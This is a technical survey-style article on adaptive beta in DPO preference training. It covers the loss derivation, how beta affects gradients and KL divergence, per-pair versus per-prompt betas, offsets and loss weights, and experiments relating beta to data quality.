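# Adaptive beta in direct preference optimization: setting KL strength by batch, by preference pair and over training

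## Background: the DPO loss and the number beta

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of fitting a model to human preferences. DPO has one coefficient of its own, beta, which sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Most people keep beta fixed for the whole run, but a family of later methods lets it vary. Understanding what those methods change requires knowing where beta comes from.

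### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

DPO usually starts from a model that has already been trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). A frozen copy of this model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the copy being trained is the policy, $\pi_\theta$. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses to a prompt. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose".

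The label on a pair records which response won but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such labels to a numerical score. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a win depends on the two rewards like this:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

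Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. DPO relies on the fact that adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability, which depends only on their difference.

### From a penalised reward to a loss

In RLHF, engineers first fit a separate reward model to the labels and then use reinforcement learning to push the policy toward high reward. The trouble is that the policy can drift into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the remedy that became standard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

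$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. Beta is the penalty per unit of divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the model's output varied and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

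This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few steps. Write the KL term as an average, so that the quantity inside the expectation is $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now move the reward into the denominator of the logarithm, which becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. That product does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum,

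$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

known as the partition function. What remains to be minimised is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the normalised product, minus $\log Z(x)$, and $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$ at all. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide. The optimal policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

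In words, the optimal probability of a response is its reference probability times a factor that grows with its reward.

As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels. (The cancellation needs the same beta on both responses.) Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response. The negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label is then the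 DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)$$

DPO training requires neither a separate reward model nor sampling from the policy during training. The loss keeps beta from the KL penalty but no longer includes the penalty as an explicit term.

### The log-ratio gap and the implicit reward margin

Two more abbreviations make the loss easier to handle. The log-ratio gap, $h$, is the policy-to-reference log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

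$$h = \rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$$

The implicit reward margin, $M = \beta h$, is the difference in reward that DPO attributes to the two responses in a pair, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses $M$ to adjust beta, so it computes the margin with a fixed baseline value, $M = \beta_0 h$, to keep those adjustments from changing $M$ itself.

At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so every pair has $h = 0$, a preference probability of one half and a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, whatever beta is.

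For example, partway through training, the log-probability of a pair's chosen response might have risen from −120 under the reference model to −118 under the policy. Its log-ratio is then +2, so the response is about seven times as likely under the policy as under the reference. If the rejected response has gone from −110 to −113, its log-ratio is −3, and it is about one twentieth as likely. The gap is $h = 2 - (-3) = 5$. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.5, the preference probability is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is about 0.474. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger beta, and adds the gap the policy would need for a preference probability of 90%.

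| Beta | Margin at h = 5 | Preference probability | Loss | Gap needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.668 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.079 | 4.4 |

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 also give $h = 5$ and the same loss, although both responses are now less likely than under the reference model. The gap can therefore grow without the preferred response becoming more likely, which *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) mentions as one possible reason why maths scores often drop after preference training.

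### What beta does, and the values in use

The last column of the table gives the usual interpretation of beta. The smaller beta is, the wider the gap the policy has to open before the loss becomes small, and the further it may move from the reference. The closed-form solution shows the same effect. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy is $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely to produce the better one, which is about 7 times at a beta of 0.5 and about 22,000 times at 0.1. Wu and colleagues call updates aggressive when beta is low and conservative when it is high.

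*Antislop* (2025) illustrates the trade-off by training Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to avoid 1,000 overused words and phrases at beta values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. At 1.0, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but the model suppressed only 74.7% of the banned items. Quality dropped markedly at the lower values.

Some papers describe the effect the other way round. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, associates larger beta with stronger updates and smaller beta with tighter anchoring to the reference. The usual account describes the policy that training would reach at the optimum, while this one fits the size of the individual steps, since beta also multiplies the gradient.

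Because of this second role, lowering beta does not always move the policy further from the reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, with the learning rate fixed and beta between 0.0005 and 0.01. Divergence from the reference was 0.54 per token at a beta of 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002, but at the smallest values the policy barely moved because the gradients were too weak. Kruzhilov estimated that divergence peaked near 0.003 in this set-up, so the reversal probably does not affect the common settings, and from 0.01 upward a larger beta still meant less movement. But the location of the peak depends on the learning rate and the length of training. The experiments also used small models with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights,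 and the effect was clearest under plain gradient descent and partly masked under the adaptive optimisers that most people use.

The loss depends on beta and the gap $h$ only through their product, so a run with half the beta and twice the gap has exactly the same loss. Kruzhilov found pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 whose loss curves nearly coincided, although their divergence from the reference differed about tenfold. Comparing losses is therefore not a valid way to choose between two betas.

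Most work uses a beta between 0.01 and 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default, 0.5 for summarisation, and values from 0.05 to 5 in a small controlled experiment on the sentiment of film reviews. Meng and colleagues searched over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when they tuned DPO as a baseline, while *Pre-DPO* (2025) reports a search over seven values from 0.005 to 1.0. In the experiments of *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), lower values gave higher scores that varied more from run to run, and 0.05 was the best compromise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, recommends starting at 0.1 and labels 0.01 "very aggressive" and 0.5 "very conservative".

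These numbers apply to DPO but not to related methods. SimPO (Meng et al.) works best with a beta of 2.0 to 2.5, but its beta multiplies an average log-probability per token. In DPO, beta multiplies a sum over the whole response, which is much larger.

### Datasets, benchmarks and win rates

The same few datasets and benchmarks recur throughout the work on adaptive beta.

Anthropic HH (for "helpful and harmless") contains about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each ends in two responses from a language model, with a human label for the better one. Reddit TL;DR is a summarisation task built on forum posts, with human preferences between pairs of summaries. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated responses from four language models, and researchers turn the ratings into pairs. In many papers, researchers keep only the UltraFeedback prompts, following a method from Meng and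 colleagues. They sample five new responses per prompt from the model they are about to train, score them with a small ranking model called PairRM, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, nearly always another language model, prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. On Anthropic HH, the baseline is normally the response that the human annotator chose. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo both provides the baseline answers and acts as the judge. Its main score is the length-controlled (LC) win rate, which adjusts for answer length so that a model cannot gain by writing more. Meng and colleagues report an LC win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct of 26.0% before DPO and 40.3% after. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving queries, also judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with baseline answers from GPT-4-0314,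 a model from March 2023. Because these baselines are old, a high score does not show how a model compares with current ones, but the benchmarks are still usable for comparing training methods.

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of TL;DR summaries with those of people. On the DPO model's outputs, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 67% to 70% of the time, depending on the prompt, and the raters agreed with each other 65% of the time. This supports trusting GPT-4's individual verdicts, but its exact win rates are less reliable. When the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, DPO's win rate against a rival method rose from 47% to 54%, although the summaries were the same. Human raters gave DPO a win rate of 58%. On Anthropic HH, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, while *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues,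 2025) used PairRM, so their win rates on that dataset can't be compared directly.

### Why let beta vary

A single beta treats every pair in the dataset alike, even though some preferences are clearer and more reliable than others. In some pairs, one response is plainly dangerous and the other is fine. In others, the responses differ only in style, or the annotator clicked the wrong button. *SP^2DPO* argues that a global beta implicitly assigns all of these pairs the same signal-to-noise ratio. Lee and colleagues make a similar criticism based on optimisation theory. The KL penalty stands in for a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference, and they see no reason why the same limit should suit every example.

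It is much less obvious whether noisy data calls for a larger or smaller beta. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a larger one, on the grounds that the model should be cautious when the data is noisy. Kruzhilov's analysis suggests the opposite. If the annotators' judgements contain noise of scale $s$, the beta in the DPO loss equals the original KL coefficient divided by $s$, so noisier labels correspond to a smaller beta when the KL coefficient is held constant.

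Adaptive methods also differ in the unit over which they vary beta. Batch-level methods use one beta for all the pairs in a training batch and recompute it for the next batch. Per-pair methods set a separate beta for each preference pair. Other methods change beta over the course of training, either on a schedule fixed in advance or in response to something measured during the run.

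## What it means to give each pair its own beta

Beta has three roles in DPO. It is the coefficient of the KL penalty, it multiplies the gradient, and it is the inverse temperature of a classifier. DPO predicts that the chosen response wins with probability $\sigma(\beta h)$, and beta sets how quickly that probability rises from 1/2 toward 1 as the gap $h$ grows. With a single beta for the whole dataset, people can tune the number without deciding which role they care about. Once beta differs between pairs, they have to decide, because a change that makes sense for one role may make no sense for another.

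Kruzhilov points out that preference labels determine only the ratio of the KL coefficient to the annotators' noise, not either one separately. Doubling beta on a pair produces the same loss whether it is meant to double the KL penalty or halve the assumed noise.

### A beta for each prompt

Suppose first that beta depends on the prompt and on nothing else. The objective is still the average reward minus a KL penalty, but each prompt's divergence now has its own coefficient, $\beta(x)$, which multiplies it before the average over prompts.

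A policy has a separate distribution over responses for each prompt. If any distribution is allowed, the choice for one prompt places no restriction on the choice for another, and the objective splits into one small problem per prompt. Within each of these problems $\beta(x)$ is a constant, so the usual derivation goes through unchanged:

$$r(x,y) = \beta(x)\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta(x)\log Z(x)$$

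The last term is still the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta(x)\,h)$.

The argument requires a fully general policy class. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) assumes this when deriving the optimum for prompts made of a question and an image. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so the problems for different prompts are not truly separate, but the same is true of ordinary DPO. The extra term also cancels only when there are two responses to compare. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) considers data with one scored response per prompt, so the model has to learn the term explicitly.

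The same logic applies to individual tokens. *2D-DPO* (2024) treats the text so far as a state and the next token as an action, and shows that beta can then vary within a response. The appendix lets beta depend on both the state and the token, but the proof moves beta outside an average over tokens, which is valid only if beta is the same for every candidate token in a given state. The proof therefore covers only a beta that depends on the state alone, where the state corresponds to the prompt in the argument above.

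It is also possible to arrive at a prompt-level beta from the noise side. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, keep the KL coefficient constant and let the amount of agreement between people vary from prompt to prompt. Nearly everyone agrees on the answer to "1 + 1 = ?", but not on the best American city to live in. They describe this with a dispersion index $\phi(x)$, which is close to 0 where people agree and 1 where every answer is as good as any other, and they derive the loss

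$$-\log\sigma\big(-2\log\phi(x)\cdot\beta h\big).$$

The effective beta is $-2\log\phi(x)$ times the ordinary one, where $\phi(x)$ is the index. An index of about 0.61 gives standard DPO. With an ordinary beta of 0.1, an index of 0.9 gives an effective beta of 0.021, and an index of 0.1 gives 0.46. Since nobody has measured the agreement on each prompt, Chen and colleagues estimate it from the entropy of the model's own predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many continuations.

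A large beta on a prompt can mean that the policy should stay close to the reference there, or that people agree about the answer. The loss is the same in both cases, but the expected result is different. Doubling the KL coefficient halves the optimal gap between two responses, while halving the noise leaves that gap unchanged and makes the labels more one-sided.

### A beta for each pair

The derivation does not directly apply when beta also depends on the responses. The KL penalty is an average over all possible responses to a prompt, so it has only one coefficient per prompt.

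Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the dataset contains all three pairs. With unit noise and a beta of 0.1 everywhere, the optimal gap is the reward difference divided by beta: 10 for A over B, 10 for B over C, and 20 for A over C. These gaps are consistent, because a gap is a difference between two log-ratios, so the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. If beta is raised to 0.2 for the pair A–B alone, its optimal gap falls to 5 while the other two stay at 10 and 20, and no policy can have all three. Training then produces a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs. Deleting the pair A–C removes the contradiction, but the derivation still fails because no single KL coefficient gives gaps of 5 and 10 for equal differences in reward.

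A batch-level beta has the same problem whenever two pairs from one prompt land in batches with different betas.

This problem does not arise in the many datasets that have only one pair per prompt, as when researchers pair the best of five sampled responses with the worst. A beta for each pair is then also a beta for each prompt, and the derivation formally holds. Lee and colleagues set a separate value for every triplet of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, and call it a KL penalty coefficient. The name is exact if each prompt has only one pair, and is otherwise an analogy. Even with one pair per prompt, the coefficient is slightly odd, because sampling two different responses to the same prompt could have produced a different value.

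Per-pair betas can be consistent under the noise interpretation. Suppose the KL coefficient stays at 0.1 for every pair, but annotators find A and B unusually easy to compare, so the noise scale is 0.5 for this pair and 1 for the others. Beta for this pair is then 0.2, as before. But the annotators now choose A 88% of the time instead of 73%, and the gap that matches 88% at a beta of 0.2 is 10, so the contradiction disappears. Setting beta per pair is therefore a factual claim that labels on high-beta pairs are more decisive than the reward difference alone would suggest, and the contradiction returns if that claim is false.

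For $\sigma(\beta h)$ to be a probability, beta must also be the same whichever response wins. Suppose a rule gives a pair a beta of 0.2 when the label is A and 0.05 when it is B. At a gap of 10 in favour of A, the two "probabilities" are 0.88 and 0.38, which add up to 1.26. Any rule based on how plausible the recorded label looks is likely to violate this condition, since flipping the label would change how plausible it looks. *SP^2DPO* uses such a rule: one of its inputs is a language model's confidence that the recorded preference is justified. This may still be a good way to train a model, but beta is then neither a KL coefficient nor a noise scale. It is best understood as a kind of weight, through its effect on the gradient.

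### What beta does to a pair's gradient

The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, which equals $\sigma(-z)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\nabla_\theta h.$$

The reference policy is frozen, so $\nabla_\theta h$ is just the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one. It gives the direction of the update. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, is the gradient weight. (If a method computes beta from the policy itself, this formula assumes that it treats the result as a constant and does not differentiate through it.)

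Beta appears twice in the gradient weight, and the two appearances pull in opposite directions once the policy ranks the pair correctly. The beta in front makes the gradient larger. The beta inside $\sigma(-\beta h)$ makes the gradient die away sooner as the gap opens. To see which effect wins, write $u = \beta h$ and differentiate with respect to beta while holding $h$ constant:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta}\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) = \sigma(-u)\,\big(1 - u\,\sigma(u)\big)$$

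Raising beta strengthens a pair's gradient when $u\,\sigma(u)$ is below 1 and weakens it when $u\,\sigma(u)$ is above 1. The change happens at $u \approx 1.28$, where the policy gives the chosen response a preference probability of about 78%. When the policy ranks the pair incorrectly, $u$ is negative, so raising beta always strengthens the gradient.

The table compares the gradient weights at betas of 0.1 and 0.2.

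| Gap h | Weight at beta 0.1 | Weight at beta 0.2 | Effect of doubling beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.099 | 0.200 | doubles |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 | doubles |
| 8.8 | 0.029 | 0.029 | none |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0036 | falls to under a third |
| 50 | 0.00067 | 0.0000091 | falls about 74-fold |

At the start of training, where every gap is zero, a pair with twice the beta pushes the model twice as hard. At a gap of 50 it hardly pushes at all. (The break-even gap of 8.8 differs from the 12.8 that $u = 1.28$ implies at a beta of 0.1, because 1.28 applies to a small change in beta and the table doubles it.)

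A larger beta is therefore not always more cautious. It lowers the gap at which the model stops learning from a pair, which is cautious, but it also makes the model approach that gap faster. Both of the opposing descriptions of beta mentioned earlier therefore have some basis. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a larger beta as more cautious, as is usual, and reports significantly higher KL divergence at betas of 0.01 and 0.05 than at 0.5, in runs matched for average answer length (the low-beta runs had an extra penalty on length). *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) instead calls a larger beta "higher alignment pressure". Adaptive methods are split in the same way over which pairs should get the larger beta.

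### Preference scale and step size

Kruzhilov's paper is the most thorough study of how beta's effect on update size interferes with its other roles. The experiments begin with a check of the gradient formula. At $h = 0$ the gradient weight is exactly $\beta/2$, so the first gradients of a run should be proportional to beta. In the HelpSteer3 runs, they were proportional to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of beta.

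The paper then uses a simple model to explain why divergence from the reference first rises and then falls as beta grows at a fixed learning rate. Suppose that learning on a pair effectively stops once its gradient weight drops to some small tolerance $\tau$, because noise or the decaying learning rate then drowns it out. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) = \tau$ and solving for the gap gives

$$h_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big).$$

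If beta is below $2\tau$, the gradient is under the tolerance from the first step and the policy never starts learning. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the final gap grows with beta until beta reaches about $4.6\tau$, then shrinks. At the peak, $\beta h$ is again 1.28, because the peak occurs where a small change in beta leaves the gradient weight unchanged.

The table gives results from the full sweep, with gaps measured on held-out pairs. The last column is beta times the median gap, for comparison with 1.28.

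| Beta | KL per token | Median gap | Beta × median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 10.2 | 0.005 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 87.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 49.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.04 | 0.130 | 24.0 | 0.96 |
| 0.075 | 0.066 | 19.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 12.0 | 3.6 |

The model matches the general shape of the results but not all the details. Kruzhilov estimates $\tau$ at about 0.0006, which puts the dead zone below 0.0012. Yet a run at 0.001, inside that zone, reached a divergence of 0.353 per token, more than the 0.290 of a run at 0.02. The average gap at the peak was 152, whereas the formula gives 429 for a single pair, so Kruzhilov fits the curve with a free vertical scale. Kruzhilov also estimates $\tau$ from the same sweep it is meant to explain, and the runs at 0.2 and 0.3 used only one seed each.

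The last column is probably more useful for per-pair methods. It suggests that 1.28 is well within the range that training reaches at ordinary betas. By the end of a run with a beta near 0.1, roughly half the pairs would be past the turning point, and raising beta would weaken their gradients while strengthening the rest. A method that assigns large betas to "important" pairs therefore emphasises them early in training but may well de-emphasise them later.

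Kruzhilov's remedy is to take the step-size role out of the loss. The centered-softplus loss subtracts $\log 2$ from the DPO loss and divides by beta:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta h}}{2}$$

Its gradient weight is $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which starts at one half for any beta. The model above then gives a final gap proportional to $1/\beta$, with no dead zone or peak. As beta approaches zero, the loss becomes $-h/2$, which keeps widening the gap with a constant gradient and was less stable in the experiments.

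For a single shared beta, the new loss has the same minimum as DPO. Under plain gradient descent, it should also produce the same model if its learning rate is beta times DPO's. Kruzhilov tested this on UltraFeedback with the same Qwen3 model as before and four seeds per setting. At a beta of 0.01, the AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate was 48.6% with standard DPO and 49.4% with centered softplus. At 0.02, the rates were 62.4% and 63.4%. On HelpSteer3, with eight seeds, they were 54.7% and 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The judge was Qwen2.5-14B rather than GPT-4 Turbo, so these rates are not comparable with published ones. The new loss performs about the same as DPO, as expected from the theory, and Kruzhilov does not claim that it beats a well-tuned DPO run.

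The two standard runs on UltraFeedback also had nearly equal losses but different policies. Kruzhilov halved the learning rate when doubling beta, and from the first epoch on the validation losses differed by at most 0.005. But the run with the smaller beta moved about three times as far from the reference, and its win rate was 14 points lower. A gap that large is one reason to ask how carefully a fixed-beta baseline was tuned.

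The proof that the minimum stays the same relies on dividing every loss by one shared number, so it does not apply to per-pair betas. Dividing each pair's loss by its own beta changes how much the pairs count relative to each other. The centered form would still give beta a clearer meaning in a per-pair method. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly, a larger beta would always reduce that pair's gradient, so it would be accurate to call a larger beta "more cautious" for those pairs.

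Users of fixed-beta DPO can mostly ignore beta's effect on step size because Adam, the optimiser that most people use, cancels most of it. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, and doubling a shared beta doubles both. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is almost complete for betas between 0.01 and 0.2, and begins to fail only at values around 0.00001 or lower. In a run on UltraFeedback with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and betas of a millionth or less, the loss stayed close to $\log 2$ and the policy hardly moved. But Adam can only cancel a factor that all the gradients share, so the effect returns when beta varies. If one pair in a batch has twice the beta of another, it still contributes twice as much to the batch gradient at $h = 0$. A beta that changes from batch to batch also affects step size to some extent, since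 Adam's running averages cover many batches.

Most relatives of DPO, including SimPO, have the same factor of beta in the gradient. IPO is an exception because it replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance between $h$ and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. Its gradient at $h = 0$ has size $1/\beta$, so a smaller beta makes the first steps larger.

### Beta, offset and loss weight

Giving each pair its own beta is one of three ways that papers on "adaptive" preference training treat pairs differently. A per-pair beta multiplies the gap. An offset $\delta_i$ is subtracted inside the sigmoid, so the chosen response has to beat the rejected one by a set amount. A loss weight $w_i$ multiplies the pair's whole loss. The table shows what each does to a pair in a run whose ordinary beta is 0.1. "Gap needed" is the gap at which the sigmoid in the loss reaches 0.9.

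| Change to the pair | Loss | Gradient weight | At h = 0 | At h = 50 | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ | 0.050 | 0.00067 | 22 |
| Own beta of 0.2 | $-\log\sigma(\beta_i h)$ | $\beta_i\,\sigma(-\beta_i h)$ | 0.100 | 0.0000091 | 11 |
| Offset of 1 | $-\log\sigma(\beta h - \delta_i)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(\delta_i - \beta h)$ | 0.073 | 0.0018 | 32 |
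| Loss weight of 2 | $-w_i\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | $w_i\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ | 0.100 | 0.0013 | 22 |

All three changes give the pair more influence at the start of training, so an experiment limited to early updates might not distinguish them. Their effects differ later because the larger beta halves the gap the policy needs to open, the offset widens it by 10, and the weight doesn't change it.

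*SP^2DPO* includes a proof that no set of fixed weights can reproduce per-pair betas. The weight would have to equal the ratio of the two gradient weights, which depends on $h$. In the example, the ratio is 2 at the start and about 0.014 at a gap of 50. However, a weight recomputed at every step from the current gap can reproduce any per-pair beta exactly, so the proof does not rule out that a well-designed changing weight would do just as well.

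Offsets make intuitive sense when some preferences are much stronger than others. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, give the example of a response with toxic content, which annotators reject far more firmly than one that is slightly worse written. Their method, ODPO, sets the offset according to the strength of the preference, and they report that it outperforms DPO, especially when pairs are scarce. Giving the same pair a larger beta would also express that the preference matters more, but training would then aim for a narrower final gap than it does under ODPO.

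Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, let the offset change during training by using a modified reference distribution that depends on the current policy. Changing the reference adds a constant to the log-ratio gap, so the modification acts as an offset. In Kruzhilov's summary of the formula, the offset is a base value plus a multiple of the pair's standardised implicit reward margin. Pairs that the policy already separates well therefore need a larger margin. A method could combine this offset with the fixed per-pair beta used in *SP^2DPO*, which describes the two as serving different purposes: AlphaDPO adjusts what margin to demand at the current stage, whereas a fixed per-pair beta sets how strongly to enforce a preference whenever it comes up.

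Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compare offsets and weights most directly, in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. People find it hard to put a number on the strength of a preference, so they propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. The implicit margin of the weaker pair then becomes the offset for the stronger one. In a first version, the offsets were unbounded and could make the loss explode, so Chittepu and colleagues clip them to a set range and compute them from a slowly updated copy of the policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with six seeds and compared their method with plain DPO, a constant offset of 1, an offset equal to the true difference in UltraFeedback scores, and a loss weight equal to that difference.

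The results depended on how they chose which preferences to compare. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, accuracy on held-out pairs was about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline, but the gain came from weak preferences, while accuracy on strong ones fell. When comparisons were drawn at random, strong preferences appeared more often. Accuracy was lower, but the model's margins tracked the true score differences better, and it had the best overall score on RewardBench, a benchmark for judging which of two responses is better. Drawing a pair more often is the same as giving it a larger weight, so this second version combines an offset with a weight. These experiments did not include a per-pair beta, so they don't show whether multiplying the gap is better than shifting it or reweighting the loss.

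## Whether the best beta depends on data quality

The argument for adaptive beta that later papers usually cite comes from Wu and colleagues. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Preference pairs differ in quality.
2. The best beta depends on the quality of the pairs.
3. The policy's own reward margins measure that quality during training.
4. Therefore, beta should follow the margins.

A preference pair can be called high-quality because its label is reliable or because it teaches the model something new, and the two often conflict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators pick the better response only 55% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2. A close pair may teach the model a subtle distinction, but its label is much more likely to be wrong. Wu and colleagues use the second sense, calling pairs of similar responses high-quality and pairs with an obvious winner low-quality.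 *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) instead classes pairs with a small reward margin as harmful.

### How pairs differ

Preference pairs vary in quality. According to *When Data is the Algorithm*, 20–30% of pairs in popular preference datasets violate "reward coherence". A pair violates it, roughly, when a reward model's scores do not support the recorded preference.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs also differ in how hard they are to learn. The study followed 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs through 40 training runs, in which four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters were each trained on ten subsets of the training data. For every pair, it recorded the step after which the implicit reward margin stayed above 0.4, which is a preference probability of about 60%. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run, so difficulty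 seems to be a fairly stable property of a pair.

Recording that step takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues also used a measure that takes less. They trained on half of a dataset, computed the DPO loss of each pair in the other half, and averaged the results over three random splits. This average validation loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the average learning step. A high loss means a small or negative margin, so the "difficult" pairs in this study are those with small or negative margins under a policy that has not trained on them.

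### The low-gap and high-gap experiment

The main evidence that the best beta depends on data quality is an experiment by Wu and colleagues on Anthropic HH. They called the original dataset "low gap" because both responses in a pair come from the same source and tend to be similar. To make a "high gap" version, they kept the chosen responses but replaced each rejected response with one from a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. A "mixed gap" dataset contained equal parts of both. They trained Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch at several values of beta.

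On low-gap data, the win rate of the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from about 42% at a beta of 0.1 to 33% at 0.5. On high-gap data, raising beta tended to improve the win rate. The pattern was less clear on mixed data. Wu and colleagues suggest that low-gap pairs contain enough information to justify large updates, whereas a low beta on high-gap pairs leads to overfitting.

*Less is More* (2025), a study of how to select preference data, suggests what can happen when beta is too low. After two epochs of training on 6,000 selected UltraFeedback pairs with a beta of 0.01, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of rejected responses from −600 to −4,600. The gap widened by about 3,000, although at this beta a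 widening of 460 already gives a preference probability of 99%.

So an easy dataset plausibly needs a larger beta, but replacing the rejected responses changed several things besides the gap in quality.

The biggest problem is probably that the new responses resemble the output of the model being trained. When the policy is itself a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, the high-gap rejected responses are roughly what it would have written before DPO. Training then makes the model's own typical output less likely, while on the original data it mostly does this to text from another assistant. A low beta lets the policy move far in this direction, which could damage the model even if the pairs were excellent. The best beta for high-gap data might therefore be larger because of where the rejected responses came from. The match is looser for the two smaller policies, since the responses come from a larger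 model in the same family.

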